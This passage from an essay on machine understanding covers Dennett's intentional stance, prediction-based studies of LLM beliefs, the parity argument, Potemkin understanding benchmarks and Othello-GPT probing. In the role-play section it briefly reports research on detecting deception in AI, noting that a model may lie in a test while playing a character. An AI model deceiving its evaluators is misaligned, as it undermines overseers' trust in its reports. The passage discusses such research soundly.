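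Beckmann and Queloz would credit the network with what they call principled understanding, which a model reaches when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. That fits what happened in training. It is less clear what the network understands. Power's team pointed out that, to a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, addition modulo 96 is the same task as multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97. Multiplication of 1, 2, 3 and 4 modulo 5 is a smaller example. There, 2 × 4 gives 3, the remainder when 8 is divided by 5. If 1 is relabelled as 0, 2 as 1 and 4 as 2, while 3 stays the same, that line becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is addition modulo 4. Every other line of the table converts in the same way. The circuit fits both descriptions, much as one electronic component can compute "and" or "or" depending on which voltage is read as true. Nanda's network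 has learned how 113 symbols combine, but nothing in its training connected those symbols with quantities.

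## Dennett's chess computer and Game of Life: understanding as a pattern in behaviour

The network that learned to add modulo 113 fits more than one description, because its circuit would suit any task with the same structure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should choose between descriptions of a system by how well each one predicts its behaviour. He applied this to minds, arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do.

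Dennett's position lies between the behavioural and mechanistic criteria. He judged a system by what it does and would do, but he thought beliefs were patterns an observer could overlook, and that in practice only a system with a rich internal organisation could produce them. He wrote more about belief than about understanding, but the two are close if understanding a subject means having many connected beliefs about it and using them.

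### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One could start from the machine's physical state and trace the effects of each key press through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett called this the *physical stance*. It would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to trace. People use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, for example to predict that the machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

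Someone who knows a chess computer's program can predict its moves by following the instructions and ignoring the physics. Dennett calls this the *design stance*, and its predictions are right as long as nothing breaks. We use it when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

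To predict the computer's move, the opponent can still ask what the best move would be for a player who wants checkmate and knows where the pieces stand. This is the *intentional stance*. If the computer's rook can safely take a queen, the opponent predicts that it will. The prediction fails if the program has a weakness, and often several moves look equally good. But in a typical position perhaps half a dozen moves are reasonable, so the method rules out most legal moves.

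In 1971 Dennett claimed only that this method works, and he did not mind whether people called the computer's information "beliefs". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. To believe a particular thing is to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

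It seems possible to invent beliefs and desires that fit any object's behaviour, so Dennett excluded cases where they yield no new predictions. The lectern in his lecture room, for example, stayed put, just as it would if it thought it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. But everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

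Dennett also considered an objection from Robert Nozick, that beliefs might only reflect our own limits as scientists. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict us. Dennett replied with an example. On the telephone, Mrs Gardner says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" and asks the caller to buy some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn of the wheels, and has no idea how the human did it. The Martian also fails to see that the two people would probably still have arrived with a bottle if they had taken a different road. We can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but it is an objective fact that it works.

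### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to specify what makes such a pattern more than a product of the observer's interpretation. He used pictures of 900 black or white dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to form five black bars, and random noise then changed some of the dots.

Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a sender can instead transmit the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to number any of 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits. With a generous 100 bits for the rule, the message takes 190. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing 225 positions would take 2,250 bits, but a more efficient code needs only about 730. With the rule, the total is about 830 bits, which is still less than 900. If half the dots are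 wrong, no code helps and the picture is random, even though the same program made it.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found that description. An observer can use the pattern without listing its exceptions. If a quarter of the dots in a pattern of bars are wrong, someone who bets on each dot using the bars alone will still win three times out of four. By contrast, Dennett remarked, nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology, although people have by selling it.

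*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) uses this idea of a pattern in its account of understanding, which it describes as forming models that predict well because they capture structure compactly. For Dennett, the observer who predicts the system has the short description, whereas in this account the system that understands has it, so a system could be easy to describe without containing a compact description of anything.

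### From cells to chess

Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, every cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If the number is two, the cell stays as it is. If it is three, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Starting with five cells gives this sequence, with each cell identified by its row and column:

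| Tick | Cells that are on |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,3), (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3), (3,1), (3,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2), (3,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) |

At tick 0, for instance, cell (1,2) has only one neighbour that is on, so it turns off. Cell (4,2) has three, so it turns on. By tick 4 the original shape has reappeared one row down and one column to the right. No cell has moved, but players call the shape a *glider* and say that it travels.

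Suppose a glider starts in the top left corner of an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells, and we want to know where it will be after 200 ticks. Updating every cell takes two million steps, and updating only the 25 cells in and around the glider still takes 5,000. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks can divide 200 by 4 and answer "50 rows down and 50 columns across". If the grid might not be otherwise empty, this shortcut carries a small risk, because a stray live cell in the glider's path could destroy it.

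Players have found many other such objects, including "eaters" that destroy gliders. Someone could in principle use these parts to build a computer that runs any program, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett imagined this computer playing chess against itself. An observer might see only a haze of dots, or gliders and eaters, or the symbols and states of a computer, or a game of chess.

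Dennett estimated that predicting a move cell by cell would mean computing a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. For three trillion cells and 300,000 ticks, this would take a machine that makes a billion updates a second more than 28 years. An observer who treats the program as a chess player can work out its likely move in their head, but will be wrong when the program plays badly.

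### Neither behaviourism nor sentences in the head

Dennett's view avoids the ice cream and axle grease objection to behaviourism because an observer ascribes beliefs and desires together and tests the whole set. But the observer can't explain away every failure. Dennett's example of an excuse that goes too far is the claim that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates.

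Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were real only if the brain contained matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett agreed that the brain might work this way, but denied that the success of the intentional stance proves it. To illustrate this, he made nearly the same black bars by another process. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced columns and thinned out in between. He then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. This produced sharp edges, although no step drew one.

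*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the same reasoning to grammar in language models, and holds that a pattern can be real and explanatory without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism. On this view, failing to find a circuit for a grammatical rule does not show that the model lacks the rule. Raphaël Millière, who is sympathetic to this view, suggested that it may understate how much studying mechanisms can explain.

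Without inner sentences to settle what a person believes, two interpretations of her can be equally good. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. Over the years they do equally well, but then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett held that even her death need not show that Brown was right about her beliefs all along, since Jones had allowed for some errors and Brown had made others. Anyone who finds this hard to accept probably thinks that beliefs are something inside Ella.

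Dennett did expect rich structure inside a believer, for practical reasons. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank just as well as the temperature of a room, so very little makes its states about heat. Suppose engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, some geography, and the job of buying fuel. Its insides have to become far more complicated, and it would work in fewer other settings. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is left in practice, though others are still possible in principle. Nanda's network resembles the simple thermostat. A language model is harder to reinterpret, because any interpretation of its states has to fit everything it can say about rooms, fuel and winter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not be satisfied, since infinitely many interpretations would remain possible in principle.

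Dennett also argued that a finite brain can't prepare separately for every situation, because the number of situations explodes, so some compact and extendable system of representation must produce the behaviour. He accepted that this system might resemble a language, since nobody had imagined a plausible alternative in any detail, but warned against taking this for granted. He treated these as empirical conclusions about the mechanisms that explain believers' behaviour, and still answered the question of what believing is in terms of the behaviour itself.

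### Predicting a language model from its beliefs

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that researchers already describe language models in terms of beliefs and goals and lack only a theory that justifies doing so. On Dennett's view, successful prediction justifies these descriptions, and researchers can measure how well the descriptions predict behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked the models three questions about how probable something was and thirteen that required a decision.

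If a model believes that a patient has a 40 per cent chance of kidney disease, that probability should determine many of its decisions. If it is told to test anyone whose chance is above 33 per cent, it should order the test. It should also accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, because the average gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. If a missed case loses 2 points and a needless test loses 1, it should order the test, because testing loses 0.6 points on average and not testing loses 0.8.

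Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. With complicated enough rules, a single number can fit any behaviour, which is a new form of the lectern problem, so they required that a higher number always make a positive decision more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also worked well for ways of posing the decision, and for whole areas, that the researchers had not used to fit the rules.

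Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. The intentional stance therefore works better on more capable models, as we would expect if they have more coherent beliefs. But assigning probabilities to yes-or-no questions is only a small part of what Dennett meant by belief, and Smolin and Wilder took no position on whether predictability is enough for having beliefs.

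### Representations without a settled agent

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act as separate requirements for having beliefs and desires. They take five conditions for representation from rival philosophical theories and argue that language models meet them all.

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
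|---|---|---|
| Information | Activations carry information about the world | Probes read properties such as grammatical number and tense |
| Causal power | Those activations help produce the output | Interventions on number and on stored facts change the output |
| Ordinary reasoning | The states lead to one another in sensible ways | GPT-4 judges whether something is a mop much as people do |
| Structure | Relations between states mirror relations between things | GPT-3, given examples of north and east, can also name south and west |
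| Selection | Something like evolution shaped the states for their job | Training keeps what improves the model's predictions |

In the test of directions, GPT-3 had to say where a single 1 was in a grid of zeros. The mop experiment described objects with different shapes, uses and histories. Both experiments examined only the models' answers, so they are indirect evidence of inner structure. The mop experimenters declined to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of objects. The probes and interventions are stronger evidence of inner structure.

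Even five successes would not settle the matter for Dennett, because his criterion concerns what a system does. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on this criterion suggestive but inconclusive. In experiments, models adjusted their offers in bargaining games after playing the other side. Agents that write software make plans, run tests and change course when a plan fails, and we naturally describe this by saying what they believe about the code and what they want to achieve.

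However, users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training produces a mix of tendencies rather than a single ordered set of aims. The first two points should matter little to Dennett, because his chess computer also got its goal from someone else and needed no memory of earlier games. The third matters more because it affects how predictable the agent is. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise thought the most serious problem was instability, meaning that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour.

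They suggested two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the variety, with the model sometimes saying what it does not believe. Smolin and Wilder's results give the first reply some support. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so the beliefs seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

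### A model that plays a character

Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that if people wrote what language models write, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative answers and believed that their words did so. He asks whether the same goes for the models. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is better described as playing a character.

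One of their examples is a guessing game in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the player regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Someone who thought the chatbot had a belief about which object it had picked would have predicted the same answer each time, whereas someone who treated it as playing the part of a person who had picked an object would have expected the answer to vary.

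Role play is therefore a rival prediction strategy, and its predictions can differ testably from those based on belief. A chatbot playing a medieval astronomer says that the sun goes round the earth. If it believes this, it should say the same after the role play ends, whereas if it is only playing a part, it will probably give the modern answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion for belief but warns that context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. A researcher who catches a model lying in a test may therefore not know whether it is trying to deceive anyone or playing a character who is.

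Dennett could accept the role-play account if it predicts better, because it still explains the character's words by the character's beliefs and desires. The account adds a second pattern, concerning the character that the text so far calls for, which makes it hard to say who has the beliefs. It casts less doubt on whether the system understands, since a character can't explain physics correctly unless the system playing it can produce the explanation. Human actors can play physicists without knowing physics because someone else wrote their lines, but nobody writes a chatbot's answers to new questions.

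### Thermostats, counterfeit people and Block's table

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a few minimal beliefs. He thought it differed from us only in degree, though the difference was very large. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) likewise note that this approach allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence. Calling a language model a believer in this sense is therefore a weak claim. Whether it understands depends much more on how many beliefs it has, how they connect and how far they predict its answers.

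Others think the stance misleads people about language models. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls it an instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse, and holds that models use the language of feelings and beliefs only because it is common in their training text. The warning about instinct is fair, since someone who hears a chatbot say it is hungry and predicts that it will look for food will be wrong. But Dennett's criterion is whether predictions succeed, and the origin of a model's words does not show that predictions based on attributing beliefs to it will fail.

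In 2023 Dennett warned in *The Atlantic* about "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted severe penalties for removing the watermarks that would identify such programs, and liability for their makers. A reader objected that, by Dennett's own standards, people may find it useful to treat the programs as if they were real. Dennett's 1971 paper contains an answer. He wrote there that we can treat a computer as having beliefs without deciding whether it is conscious or a moral agent, so a program might have beliefs and still be a counterfeit person.

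Block's table is a harder case. It answers as Aunt Bertha would, so anyone who knows her beliefs and desires can predict its replies as well as hers. The description "it says what Bertha would say" is also far shorter than the table's list of replies, which would be too large for the universe. By Dennett's 1981 and 1991 standards, then, the table's behaviour contains a real pattern and the table is a believer, at least for an hour. His argument about exploding possibilities explains why nobody will ever meet such a table, but the table would still count as a believer. To deny that, Dennett would need a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, such as his earlier limit on searching, which Block had already counted as a concession.

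## Exams made for people: should the same answers earn the same verdict?

Dennett judged people, chess computers and thermostats by the same standard, how well we can predict their behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Many people who reject his theory of belief still think humans and machines should face the same test. If a student and a language model give the same good answers in an exam, it seems unfair to say that only the student understands the subject.

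This is the *parity argument*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without examining their brains.
2. Language models now say and do the same things.
3. If two systems behave alike, crediting only one of them with understanding is a double standard.
4. So we should credit language models with understanding.

### The polite convention

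In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, you can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same would hold for people, so each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. People avoid this argument through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine that talked well enough rather than give it up for people.

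Turing also pointed out that teachers already use an oral exam, the *viva voce*, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as an easy contrivance.

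In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that the problem of other minds has no solution. Physicists can't observe quarks, but their theories need quarks to explain the evidence. He thought minds were different, because a complete account of how a body works would explain everything a person does whether or not the person experiences anything. Since we judge other people by their behaviour for lack of anything better, he saw no reason to refuse robots the same benefit of the doubt. He proposed a harder test than Turing's, requiring the machine to handle real objects as people do. He found it hard to imagine a machine talking sensibly about objects for a lifetime without having encountered any. Language models have since learned to talk about objects mostly from text, which counts against his doubt, although none has faced a test that long.

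Harnad thinks that asking whether something understands is asking whether it has a mind, and that having a mind means having experiences. If he is right, looking inside the machine would not help, and behaviour is the only guide. But if understanding consists in grasping connections, it may leave traces that researchers can look for, such as the features that link Dallas to Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison with other minds is then much weaker, because we could know more about a model than Harnad thought we could know about each other.

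### Starting from what ChatGPT does

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the boldest recent version of the argument in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from simple observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and corrects itself.

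Cappelen and Dever then add a series of links between mental abilities. Whatever understands English questions knows what English words mean. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so believes them. Answering is an action, actions need intentions, and intentions bring goals. Choosing actions that serve those goals takes reasoning. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, though they set aside whether it is conscious. They hold that none of this depends on ChatGPT's inner workings, because we discover a great deal about each other's minds without probing neurons.

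Every later step in the argument depends on the first observation, and a critic will say that this observation assumes what they set out to prove. They answer that seeing that a model understands a question is an ordinary observation, as it is with people. But the crowds around Clever Hans would have said they could see a horse doing sums, when they saw only a horse tapping its hoof.

Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about mistakes. They call it the "performance–existence fallacy" to conclude from a system's poor performance that it has no mental capacities at all. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to deny us minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a few blunders prove a model mindless. It is less useful for deciding whether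 a model understands a particular subject, since a child who gives irrelevant answers about fractions has a mind but probably does not understand fractions.

### Why the same score can mean less

The usual reply to the parity argument is that we already know something about how people work when we judge them. Grzankowski made this point about tests for children, whom we know to work much as adults do. Using such knowledge in judging people is not a double standard.

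Suppose that 600 of 1,000 students understand a subject, and that an exam passes 95 per cent of those who understand it and 5 per cent of those who don't. Then 570 students with understanding pass, along with 20 without it, so 97 per cent of those who pass understand the subject. Now suppose that 1,000 language models take the exam, and that 600 of them understand the subject and pass at the same 95 per cent rate. The models have read thousands of old exam papers, so 60 per cent of those without understanding also pass. That makes 570 passes with understanding and 240 without, so only 70 per cent of the models that pass understand the subject. By the same reasoning, a pass is weaker evidence of understanding for the models than for the students, because more of the models can pass without it.

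A defender of parity can answer that people judged each other's understanding long before anyone knew anything about brains. They did, but they had a lifetime's experience of which human abilities go together. Queloz and Beckmann accept that a human brain does many things at once, but argue that the relevant abilities go together reliably enough in people that someone who explains a thing well can usually also make predictions about it and diagnose its faults. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, so one good performance is weak evidence that the next will be good.

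### Potemkin understanding

If this reply is right, language models should sometimes pass a test that would settle whether a person understands, then fail at something a person who passed could easily do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look inhabited.

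They propose that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. In their account, a concept is a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. A person's *interpretation* of the concept is how they would sort every example, and only one interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation.

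A haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand it in only two ways, by thinking that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem counts.

| Poem | Correct view | "The middle line has eight" | "Any three lines" | An odd machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
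| 4-4-4 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |

The second poem is a keystone by itself. Both kinds of mistaken person call it a haiku, so any person who rejects it must have the correct view. The machine in the last column also rejects it but accepts the third poem, a combination that no person in the example shows. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern *potemkin understanding*. It means that a keystone for people need not be one for machines.

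In their main experiment, the keystone was a definition. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, asking it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting.

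The researchers doubled the error rates for judging examples, so that a model that only guessed would score 1. Their overall figure of 0.55 therefore means the models got 27.5 per cent of these questions wrong. The table gives the undoubled rates.

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when writing them | Wrong when editing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
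| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

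They also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced examples and counterexamples of the concepts, then judged them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. In another test, Claude wrote a question about how two people were related if the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

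### What the experiment leaves open

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. The researchers tested no people, so nobody knows how many of the same questions a person who could define the concepts would get wrong. The post's author guesses that it would be fewer than the models did. The post also objects that the doubling inflates the results, but it halves all three columns when the researchers had doubled only the first, so its figures of about 20 per cent for writing and editing are half what they should be.

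Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter keystone, which also required several correct judgements about examples, and found that models that passed it did only slightly better on further examples. As evidence that the tasks were not too hard, they showed selected mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make. That is weaker evidence than a comparison group, because some of the tasks look demanding. For game theory, a model might have to write a table of nine outcomes, with eighteen different numbers, in which a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse). Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still get such a table wrong at the first attempt. For the psychological biases, where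 the models had to spot biases in Reddit posts, the right answer was the majority view of three hired experts.

The rate of self-contradiction also varied a great deal between models. Answers from OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted each other less than 2 per cent of the time, and those from DeepSeek-R1 2 per cent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got more than half of the editing tasks wrong, so conflicting notions of the same concept can't be the main cause of its errors.

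All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work has found a related weakness. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that none of the tested models caught. In another 78 cases, both of the models that reason at length before answering accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, without saying that the failure must be in the primary component. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem in its reasoning and then dismissed it. Some of these errors may come from charitable reading, since a human reader might also supply the missing words without noticing.

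Mancoridis and colleagues asked models more questions and got worse answers, without looking inside any model. Even if we take their results at face value, they count against the second premise of the parity argument, that models behave as people do. A defender of the behavioural criterion can accept this, because the results don't show that understanding depends on inner workings. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) goes further and holds that a test is valid only if a system without the relevant mechanism can't pass it. That requirement assumes that the ability being tested is a mechanism, which is what the behavioural and mechanistic criteria disagree about.

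### When failures mislead

Tests made for people can also make a model look worse than it is. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists the use of benchmarks meant for humans among the assumptions researchers carry over from people to models. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two resulting errors. Researchers may overlook conditions that prevent a competent model from performing well, or dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

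Haikus illustrate the first error. A language model receives text as tokens, which need not match syllables, so it could know what a haiku is and still miscount syllables, as a person might in a foreign language they had only read. This could explain some of the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues recorded, but only about four of their 32 concepts depend on the sound of words, and the models also made many mistakes about game theory.

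Nanda's small network shows that competence can be hidden. Partway through training, it had built much of the rule for modular addition, but memorised answers still masked the rule in its output. An example of the second error would be to deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add only because it adds 36 and 59 by a method that no school teaches.

Mancoridis and colleagues took GPT-4o's failed rhyme as a sign that its concept of rhyme was incoherent, but the model may know what a rhyme is and still fail to write one. People also write bad rhymes, and when they notice the mistake on rereading, we take that as a sign that they know what a rhyme is. A model produces its text one token at a time and can't go back and change a word, so its earlier words may leave it no way to complete the rhyme. If that were the main problem, a model that works through its answer before giving it should do much better.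 DeepSeek-R1 does this, and it was the best of the seven models at judging examples, but about average at writing them and joint worst at editing them.

Defenders of a model need to run checks like this one. Otherwise they can blame every failure on the test conditions, and no result could count against the model, much as no behaviour could count against Dennett's example of a belief in foil-wrapped chocolates. A researcher can change the condition that supposedly interferes and see whether the mistakes disappear, or she can look for the hidden ability inside the model, as with Nanda's network.

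## Othello-GPT: a board found inside a model

A hidden ability inside a model is easier to look for when researchers know exactly what they hope to find. Board games help because the rules determine the position of every piece after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board, and then looked inside it for a representation of the board.

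### What a list of moves leaves out

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs in the middle, and black moves first. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't trap any discs misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

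Letters name the rows from top to bottom, and numbers name the columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, while D5 and E4 are white. If black opens at C5, D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White answers at C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4, so D5 turns white. Black then plays D6, and D5 turns black again.

After the moves C5, C6 and D6, the disc on D5 has changed colour three times, but D5 isn't in the list of moves. Finding out whose disc is on D5, and so which moves are legal next, requires replaying the game.

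Othello-GPT received only lists of moves. Each of the 60 squares where players can put a disc was one token, which the model initially represented with random numbers. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies below B4, or that there was a board at all. Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

On games outside its training data, the network trained on random games chose an illegal next move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Black has only four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate on move lists outside its training data was still 0.02 per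 cent. Some positions that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, with the moves in a different order, but recognising them would take more than a stored list of games.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, like the one in the Dallas example, did badly, but non-linear probes, which are tiny neural networks, did much better.

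| Network | Squares wrong, best linear probe | Squares wrong, best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler, linear representation. Neel Nanda had noticed that the probes were testing for the wrong property. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

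Suppose a network stores two numbers, m and t. The number m is 1 if the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The number t is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

| About to move | Disc on D5 | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

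The disc is black exactly when m × t is 1, but a linear probe can't multiply m by t. It can only compute w₁m + w₂t + b and classify the disc as black if the result is positive. To get both black rows right, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. To get both white rows right, −w₁ + w₂ + b and w₁ − w₂ + b must both be negative, so 2b must be negative. No value of b satisfies both conditions. A probe for "mine" instead of "black" only needs m.

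Linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty". The black/white probes could still usually tell an empty square from an occupied one, because that depends only on whether someone has played there.

The relative labels also suit the task, since the same rules apply to both players. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attended only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attended only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same kind of linear board, even in a network with a single layer.

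### Editing the board

Li and colleagues also changed the board inside the network to test whether the network uses it. After black opens at C5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose a researcher then alters the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white instead of black. On the altered board, C6 is no longer legal, B5, D3 and F5 become legal, and C4 and E6 stay legal. If the network uses its board to choose moves, its predictions should change in the same way, even though no real game contains this position.

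The researchers ran edits of this kind on 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that can't. They counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position on the ordinary boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Measured against the same altered boards, its unedited predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors per position, by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

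### Is the board represented, or only decodable?

These experiments give three arguments that the network itself represents the board, and that the board is not just a product of the researchers' tools.

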